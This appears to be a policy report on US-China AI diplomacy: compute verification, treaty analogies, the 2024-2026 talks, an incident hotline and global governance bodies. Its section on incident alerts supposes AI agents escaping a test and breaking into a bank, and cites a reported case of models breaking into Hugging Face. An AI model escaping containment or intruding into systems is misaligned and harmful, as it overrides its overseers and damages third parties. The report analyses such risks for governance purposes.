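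### Research that rivals can share

The two countries could develop these methods together before agreeing to any limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers of joint research. It might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival to catch up, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They compared four areas of research:

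- **Verification methods** are among the safest to share. A better way to prove how much compute a run used doesn't make the model any more capable. A participant might plant a flaw that would let it fake compliance later, so the designers should publish their work and reward outsiders who find flaws.
- **Common procedures** are also fairly safe, because they mostly put existing knowledge into writing. For example, the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing would work better if both sides used the same definition of an AI incident. Governments may still push for standards that favour their own companies.
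- **Shared infrastructure** is riskier. Software for running tests may be harmless, but researchers could use a shared computing cluster to build dangerous systems.
- **Ways of testing models** vary. Experts can compare tests for bias without much risk, but a test of hacking ability may reveal weaknesses in a country's networks. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it. Researchers found that simply telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks.

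The label "safety research" is a poor guide to what rivals can share. Training a model on human ratings can make it both safer and more useful, so sharing improvements in that technique could help a competitor. A better example for cooperation is the early 1960s decision by the United States to give the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made an accidental war less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful.

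### Lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It keeps accounts of the material, sends inspectors, and uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. A chip register would resemble the agency's accounts. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's other methods with possible AI equivalents. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that China already admits IAEA inspectors, who work alongside Chinese regulators.

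An AI agreement would be harder to check than a nuclear one for three reasons. First, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount does not shrink each year, while better software cuts the computing power needed for a given AI capability threefold annually. Second, uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can find with a cotton swab, but a calculation may leave none unless somebody records it. Third, a government could copy a trained model onto a few storage drives, hide them before inspectors arrived, and later run the model on chips the inspectors had not found.

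Missile treaties are a closer parallel to network monitoring. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left through its gates, without needing to see the production line. A device on a data centre's network cables would work on the same principle.

Chemical weapons also resemble AI in that ordinary industry uses many of the same ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors into commercial plants but lets owners protect trade secrets. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and inspectors verified its destruction. Investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Inspectors can verify what a government declares much more easily than they can prove it has declared everything, and the same would be true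 of chips.

Harack and colleagues note that the naval powers needed no inspectors when they limited their fleets in the 1920s, because nobody could hide a battleship. An AI limit that only a 450-megawatt data centre could break would be almost as easy to check. If 320 chips were enough to break it, the limit would be more like a ban on a chemical that any laboratory could make.

### Secrets and spies

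Inspectors might learn how security works in a data centre, which may hold the most valuable AI models and some military secrets. Both governments would expect some of the other side's inspectors to be spies. Rivals have managed this problem before under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors of limited resolution and let the observed country inspect the aircraft first. An AI agreement could likewise limit what the network devices record. Governments could also make inspections easier by keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment.

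The neutral data centre is meant to keep each country's data from the other, but a successful break-in could expose the most valuable models of both countries at once, so every major intelligence agency would have reason to attempt one. Neither government is likely to send its best models there until the centre has handled less sensitive data safely for some time, which is one reason to build it well before an agreement depends on it.

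### Smuggled chips

A register based on official sales would miss the many Nvidia chips smuggled into China. Beijing might not know where they all are, and companies that admitted to having them could face American penalties. The two governments could offer an amnesty for chips that owners declared by a set date. After that, anyone with an undeclared chip would be breaking the agreement.

If the register then covered every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, and some of it would fail each year. But better training methods could more than make up for those losses. If efficiency tripled in a year while a tenth of the hidden chips failed, the rest could do 2.7 times as much useful training as the whole stock could before. An amnesty would therefore have to bring most of the hidden chips onto the register early.

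### What happens after a violation

Detecting a violation doesn't stop it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed after the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew in 2019. Some researchers want chips that stop working unless a regulator regularly renews their licence. Ansari thinks many governments would refuse to give anyone that power, because whoever held it could shut down their data centres in a dispute. Requiring both Washington and Beijing to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk, but a government that broke the agreement could then block the shutdown of its own chips.

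Detecting violations early would help even if no outside body could punish them. If Washington discovered a banned training run after three weeks, it could resume its own training before China had gained much. Knowing this would give Beijing a reason not to cheat, and Washington would have the same reason. The parties could also agree to treat refusing an inspection as a violation, so that neither government could gain time by keeping inspectors out. The threat of resumed training would fail if a single undetected run could give the cheater a decisive advantage, so anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly should demand much stricter checks.

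Both countries would also need officials with the authority to judge the evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside oversight. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that many Chinese ministries and security agencies have an interest in AI, but none has clear authority to assess the risks of frontier models. Until one does, American inspectors who find evidence of a violation might not know which agency to contact.

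## What the US-China talks on AI have produced

Washington and Beijing have not agreed to limit their AI development. Since 2024 they have produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a promise to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. These results are modest, but they are the best available evidence on whether the rivals can cooperate. Each government publishes its own account of their meetings, so a commitment that appears in both accounts is more credible than one that a single official describes on television.

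### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in the state newspaper *China Daily* that both sides called the talks "constructive". But the two sides made no decisions and issued no joint statement, according to China-US Focus. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) links the lack of progress to the make-up of the delegations, and urges both countries to send technical experts as well as senior officials.

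In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it the firmest commitment they have made about military AI. It covers only the decision to launch, not software that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response. A false alarm from such software could leave a president only minutes to decide. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and want the two sides to agree on red lines instead.

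The promise required little of either country, since neither had announced a plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. After the Geneva talks, the two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Most results of Trump's visit to Beijing concerned trade. The two governments agreed to create a Board of Trade, which is now working on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of imports on each side. But Bessent ranked planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

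Four days after Trump's visit ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. So both governments had publicly committed to talks, though not to any particular result.

### Washington, September 2026

The first session took place just before Xi's state visit, during a regular round of trade talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's Ministry of Commerce calling it the countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, wording that is consistent with the earlier AI talks in Geneva. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US used the session to propose an alert system for AI incidents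 that threaten national security.

Attaching AI to the trade talks helps because those negotiators meet often and report directly to their presidents, but they specialise in tariffs, not AI. A dispute over soya beans or rare earths could also interrupt the safety talks, and the countries' trade truce expires in January 2027.

On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence where it was and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire). China's account supports him only in part. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed no limit on AI development but called for more dialogue, human control of AI and joint efforts to prevent its misuse.

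The White House published the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list of eight results. On AI, the two texts compare as follows:

| Subject | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
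| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Change of terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two governments agree on the substance but not on what to call the technology. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Beijing responded politely to the new term but kept using "artificial intelligence". In China's account of the later Shenzhen meeting, Trump talks about "super intelligence" and Xi about "artificial intelligence".

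The two terms don't always mean the same thing, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could take "super intelligence" in the researchers' sense and argue that an ordinary model cannot cause an "SI incident". The two sides could prevent this by agreeing on a list of incidents that the channel covers.

Neither text contains a limit, an inspection or a penalty. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position rules out an international regulator, but it would still allow an agreement between the two countries on, for example, testing.

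### Did the leaders agree on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen?

In October, American and Chinese officials were discussing whether to make AI cooperation an outcome of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). After the leaders met on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on basic safety measures.

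In an interview with NBC, Trump said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The two remarks are compatible, since minimum guardrails need not amount to strong regulation.

China's official account mentions no guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The fuller Chinese version, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), also reports that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path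 Ahead* (2026) publicises a Fox News interview, which, like the NBC interview, is not an agreed text.

So the leaders seem to have agreed that some guardrails would be good, without choosing any. The headline overstated the result.

The pledge on military AI has the same weakness. Bessent announced it on CNBC the next day and worded it in several ways, according to AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

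These versions would allow very different weapons. If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, that would break the first version, because the software would be making military decisions alone, but satisfy the last, because a human launched the operation. China's account contains only Xi's general call for human control, so nobody outside the talks can tell which version, if any, Beijing accepted. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments published it.

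The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The plan could include AI, but China's account of the meeting gives no details.

### The November session and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. ChinaTechNews reported that on 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to discuss how to test AI and keep human judgement in command of it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the session was still due. China's account of the leaders' meeting does not mention a session, and neither did Bessent in his reported remarks afterwards.

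A meeting could have taken place quietly. Bessent was in Shenzhen, and 杨 and 王 list He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations, among those who joined Xi. Either government might also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. But there is no public list of participants, and nothing shows that the technical experts MacCarthy and Schonander consider essential were there.

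Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to address unresolved issues on tariffs and the trade truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI there is more likely to come from the presidents' private meeting than from the summit.

### How an incident alert would work

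The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks. On 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it may not be working yet. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An alert would probably go through these stages:

1. **Discovery:** The American developer notices that its agents have escaped.
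2. **Report:** The developer tells the US government.
3. **Decision:** Officials judge whether the incident is serious enough for an alert.
4. **Warning:** Washington tells Beijing which model is involved, what it is attacking and how to recognise it.
5. **Response:** Chinese officials warn the bank, tell Washington what they can see and perhaps ask for help.

Without the warning, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American cyberattack and retaliate. The two governments have publicly agreed on little beyond the principle that each should be able to send such a warning. Even a perfect communication line would not help if the first stage took nearly two weeks, as it did at OpenAI in July.

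EconoTimes reports that nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel. An AI agent can do damage within minutes, so both governments would need people on duty at all hours who understand the technology and can reach decision-makers. China would also have to decide which agency is in charge.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear which incidents would qualify for an alert or what each side would have to tell the other. If the threshold is too low, staff will receive so many reports of minor faults that they may miss a serious one. If it is too high, warnings will come too late or not at all. The American proposal to cover only threats to national security leaves each government to decide what counts as such a threat.

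Bessent wants each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models", but a government may not know about incidents involving open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Washington would have the evidence and Beijing might know nothing about it. A useful agreement would therefore let the victim's government ask questions as well as receive warnings.

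Finally, the two governments have not said what either must do after one sends an alert. They could require the sender to shut the system down, share technical details or report again within a set time. They would also have to decide what the receiver may do with the information, since details of how an AI system broke into a bank could help someone else repeat the attack. Without such rules, a government could meet its obligations by sending a vague message.

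A warning may also be false. A government that had attacked deliberately could claim that its AI had escaped, and the other side might not be able to check. The other side would probably take a warning more seriously if it came before the damage was discovered and included details that only the developer could know.

### What earlier hotlines suggest

Berkowitz notes that commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real line between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, carried written messages. In 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake during a war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying to the ship and were not joining the war. An AI alert would likewise be meant to explain a suspicious act before a rival misreads it.

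Washington and Beijing set up a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. They have also used other military contacts, with mixed results:

- **2001:** An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them.
- **October 2020 and January 2021:** General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack.
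- **August 2022:** China cancelled several kinds of military talks after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts in November 2023.
- **February 2023:** American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. The main obstacles were usually political rather than technical. Chinese officers may need political approval before they speak, and Beijing has used silence to show displeasure. Chinese officials have also argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast.

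An AI alert might avoid some of these problems. China would gain little by ignoring a warning that an escaped program is inside one of its banks, and its officials could act on a written message without negotiating. But the side responsible for an accident may not send an alert, because that means admitting that its own model is dangerous. A developer may hide the problem from its government, or a government may hope to fix it before anyone notices. The Soviet Union told the world about the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident only after Sweden had detected the radiation.

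Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each to warn the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. It also required the weapon's owner to try to make it harmless. An AI agreement could copy both duties by naming the incidents that require a warning and obliging the developer's government to stop the system.

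In September the American and Chinese armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The two governments will have to decide which communication channel to use if, for example, an AI-controlled drone hits a ship.

### A first step or a show?

Optimists can point out that the two governments have moved from a single meeting in 2024 to a named dialogue and a specific project. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a September summit without major breakthroughs. In the same article, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents. The presidents also went ahead with their November meeting despite the new American chip rule.

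MacCarthy and Schonander would accept the lack of binding promises. They want a modest exchange of technical advice on shared problems such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and would keep chip controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Officials could then compare testing methods without settling the larger rivalry.

Sceptics can reply that officials were also hopeful in 2024. After Geneva, American ambassador Nathaniel Fick predicted that the new channel would help the two countries find areas for cooperation, but no second round followed for more than two years. Semafor reported in May that some critics thought the new talks could backfire. Trump's public statements give Beijing little reason to expect American limits on AI. However, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials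 were discussing guardrails in private while he rejected them in public, so his statements may understate what American negotiators would accept.

Experts also disagree about whether the talks can go further while chip controls are tightening. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes makes technical talks harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests that Washington consider relaxing the controls in exchange for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander's narrower agenda is more realistic for now, given opposition in Congress to selling China more chips. But it probably could not produce limits on training, because Beijing would want something valuable in return for them.

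So far, the talks show that the rivals can cooperate when it costs them almost nothing. Several events would help to show whether they can do more:

| Event | Sign of a real first step | Sign of a show |
|---|---|---|
| The overdue dialogue session | Both sides name the date, participants and next meeting | Neither side publishes anything, or the date keeps slipping |
| Setting up the channel | Named offices, a joint definition of an incident and regular test messages | No named contacts by the middle of 2027 |
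| The military pledge | Both governments publish the same wording | It remains a remark by Bessent |
| A quarrel over Taiwan, tariffs or chips | AI officials keep meeting | One side suspends the talks, as China did with military talks in 2022 |
| A serious AI accident | The responsible government warns the other before the news breaks | The other government learns about it from its own victims or the press |

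The last event would be the strongest evidence, because a government that reported its own accident would be accepting embarrassment to protect a rival. But the public might not hear of such an alert for years, since both governments could prefer to keep it secret. The first two events are easier to observe, although a government that only wanted to look cooperative could also hold meetings and send test messages.

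## What the rivalry has done to worldwide AI governance

Washington and Beijing have promised each other little about AI, so other governments have tried to write rules that would cover them both. The rivalry has not stopped these efforts, and it has even led both powers to found their own international groups, mainly to win partners and customers. The rivalry has more clearly damaged rules for military AI. Many other rules are weak for different reasons, such as company lobbying and slow diplomacy.

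### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China despite criticism at home, and the United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Who signed | United States | China | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union (EU) | Signed | Signed | To study the risks of frontier AI together |
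| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders' declaration) | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | To cooperate through national AI safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed | To make AI "inclusive and sustainable" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Signed | To support voluntary projects on access, skills and research |

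The most concrete result came from companies. In Seoul sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.

By the Paris summit, the hosts had dropped "safety" from the event's name. President Emmanuel Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and warned them against technology deals with authoritarian governments. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain complained that it was vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

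The rivalry with China helps explain Vance's speech, but it explains much less of what the summit hosts wanted. France hoped to attract data centres and promote its own developer, Mistral. India wanted wider access to AI for poorer countries, and its ministers counted more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment at the New Delhi summit. Both governments would probably have had these aims even if the United States and China had not been rivals.

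Washington and Beijing both signed again in New Delhi, probably because the declaration did not bind them to anything. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the word "voluntary" appears ten times. On security, the participants recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, but its signatories had at least acknowledged those dangers.

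### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies that deal only with non-military AI. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has forty experts, no more than two from any country, who review published research and write a yearly summary. The summary may inform policy but may not recommend it. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers can discuss the panel's findings and compare their own rules.

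China supports both bodies. The United States let the terms pass without a vote, but opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. It lost the vote 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay, and most American allies voted the same way as China. In New Delhi a week later, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

American opposition did not stop the panel or the Dialogue from starting work. Two Americans sit on the panel, and the Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. But Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, finds that the UN has done little of substance to regulate AI. Neither body can make binding rules, and he saw no discussion of a treaty. The panel also cannot make developers show it unreleased models, where new dangers are likely to appear first.

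### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created an organisation outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members. Many other governments did not sign, although the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the conference held alongside the launch.

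WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, align technical standards and encourage open-source projects. Magliveras notes that it covers only civilian AI. Its members will meet in a Council, which must seek consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails. Companies may help fund WAICO if the Council approves. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting data centres or punishing developers.

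The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified it on 6 November 2026. 第一财经 reported three days later that China was the first country to ratify, so the agreement apparently still needed two more. Magliveras worries that the organisation could begin work with only three members, which would make it little more than a private arrangement.

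*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, presents three experts' differing views of the organization's purpose. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 expects it to normalize state control of information as members carry Chinese ideas into more influential forums. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, links it to an effort to make Chinese open-weight models the world's default. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks it mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries. Blablová's description fits best so far, because Xi's specific promises were training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings.

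Blablová adds that the organisation could make AI safer if it persuaded Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously. China could use the organisation for this without American consent, but has announced no plan to do so.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier AI proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He evidently did not want to treat it as a rival to the UN. WAICO may strengthen China's position at the UN, since Blablová expects its members to become a standing group of supporters for Beijing.

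### The American offer

The Trump administration wants countries to adopt American technology, whether or not they agree on rules. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for foreign markets. The government chooses which packages to support and can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. In New Delhi, Kratsios also presented a Tech Corps, which would send volunteers abroad to help people use American AI.

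In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI equipment. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India joined during its AI summit in February.

The Chinese and American offers are quite similar. Both include technology and training, and neither limits how powerful a model may be. Competition between them could lower prices for poorer countries, but it also gives each supplier a reason not to demand costly safety measures from its customers.

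Washington has made its offer less attractive by changing its export policies so often. Blablová thinks these changes may make China look like the more stable partner.

### Are two blocs forming?

Many commentators expect the world to divide into an American AI bloc and a Chinese one. The membership lists only partly support this. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, names 37 countries that had signed the WAICO agreement by August. Comparing its list with others gives these results:

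- **New Delhi declaration:** 19 of the 37 had also endorsed this text, along with the United States.
- **Global Partnership on AI, a group that includes the United States:** Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to it and also signed the WAICO agreement.
- **BRICS:** seven of its eleven members are on the WAICO list. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not.
- **Pax Silica:** none of the eight countries named above as joining the United States is on the WAICO list.

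The overlap with the New Delhi declaration is weak evidence against the bloc theory, because the declaration required so little that even Russia and Iran could endorse it. Pax Silica is a better test because it concerns supplies that governments might one day withhold. On that test, the two groups look much more separate, and BRICS members are divided between them.

We still can't tell from a country's membership whose technology it uses. None of the WAICO functions that Magliveras describes would stop a member from buying Nvidia chips. Washington's November rule tightened exports both to Singapore, a Pax Silica member, and to Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which signed the WAICO agreement. If firm blocs form, the terms of chip sales will probably be the cause. Washington has already required Gulf states to drop Chinese technology in return for American AI, a choice that no declaration has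 forced.

### What countries in the middle do

Some governments deal with both powers. At WAICO's launch in Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said the organisation could become a leading institution. Eight months earlier, his government had agreed to buy up to $2 billion of advanced chips from Nvidia. Kazakhstan gets access to American hardware and a voice in a Chinese organisation, but either power could later demand that it choose between them.

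Other countries are trying to build their own AI. The Indian company Sarvam presented new language models during the New Delhi summit, and France supports Mistral. A national model can handle local languages better and keep working if a foreign company cuts off access. But India and France still depend mainly on American chips.

Smaller countries are more likely to need partners. Participants in a November 2026 summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At 2025 prices, a pool of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $31 million, plus the building and electricity. Its users could adapt open-weight models for hospitals or schools, but the pool would be only a two-hundredth the size of the largest AI supercomputer in 2025. The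 participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, but they cannot enforce that themselves because no Caribbean country hosts a frontier developer.

### Rules for military AI

Governments have held three international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and support from the two powers has fallen each time.

- **The Hague, February 2023:** more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use.
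- **Seoul, September 2024:** about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China did not.
- **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026:** only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration. Neither power did.

In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while rivals did not. His account is the most direct evidence that rivalry weakens international rules on AI. Rivalry is not the only cause, since some delegates said that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had also made countries hesitate to sign.

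China refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but it was still willing to accept some limits. Two months later, Xi affirmed a narrower version of that principle with President Biden in Lima. Beijing may have disliked the blueprint's broader wording, or preferred to make such a promise directly to Washington. Either way, the two powers could agree between themselves on something they had failed to endorse together in a larger group.

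### Rivalry, lobbying or slow institutions?

Negotiations where the rivalry was absent help show how much damage it has done. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote a binding convention on AI without China, so Chinese obstruction cannot explain the convention's weaknesses. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the negotiations took about two years and required trade-offs to reach consensus. The United States and several allies pressed for freedom to decide how far the rules should apply to private companies, and the final text gives governments that choice. It also exempts national defence. The United States signed in September 2024, but Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified the convention.

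The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to foreign companies that sell AI in Europe. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules would hurt Europe's competitiveness. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. The global race played some part in this, but European standards bodies were also late in writing the technical standards that companies needed to comply.

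The UN is slow even when most governments agree. Member states decided in September 2024 to create the panel and the Dialogue, but the Dialogue did not meet until 22 months later. By then, developers in both countries had released several new generations of models. At that pace, the UN will struggle to regulate AI even if nobody tries to stop it.

The rivalry with China is one of several reasons Washington opposes UN rules on AI. Trump and his officials often warn that regulation would help China win. But in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, most of which had nothing to do with AI. His administration would probably have resisted a UN regulator even if China had no AI industry, though the rivalry gives it a popular argument for doing so.

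### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

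OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. An agreement can therefore include leading American developers without their government. Rivalry between countries cannot explain why the companies split, because all five are American. The signatories can also easily avoid their commitment, since each can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate.

Guterres went further two weeks later, at the end of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, when he urged governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common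 ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A year is very little time, given that the Council of Europe took two years to agree on a text among far fewer countries. Guterres has also missed such a deadline before. In the same Security Council speech, he was still asking governments to begin negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which he had called for in 2023 with a deadline of 2026. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the new framework.

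Trump had rejected global AI regulation while in Shenzhen, four days before Guterres spoke in Barbados. The General Assembly could adopt a framework without American support, as it did with the scientific panel, but its resolutions do not bind American companies. Governments could still write the same testing requirements into their own laws and apply them to any company that wanted to sell AI in their countries. If enough large markets took part, American and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to comply.
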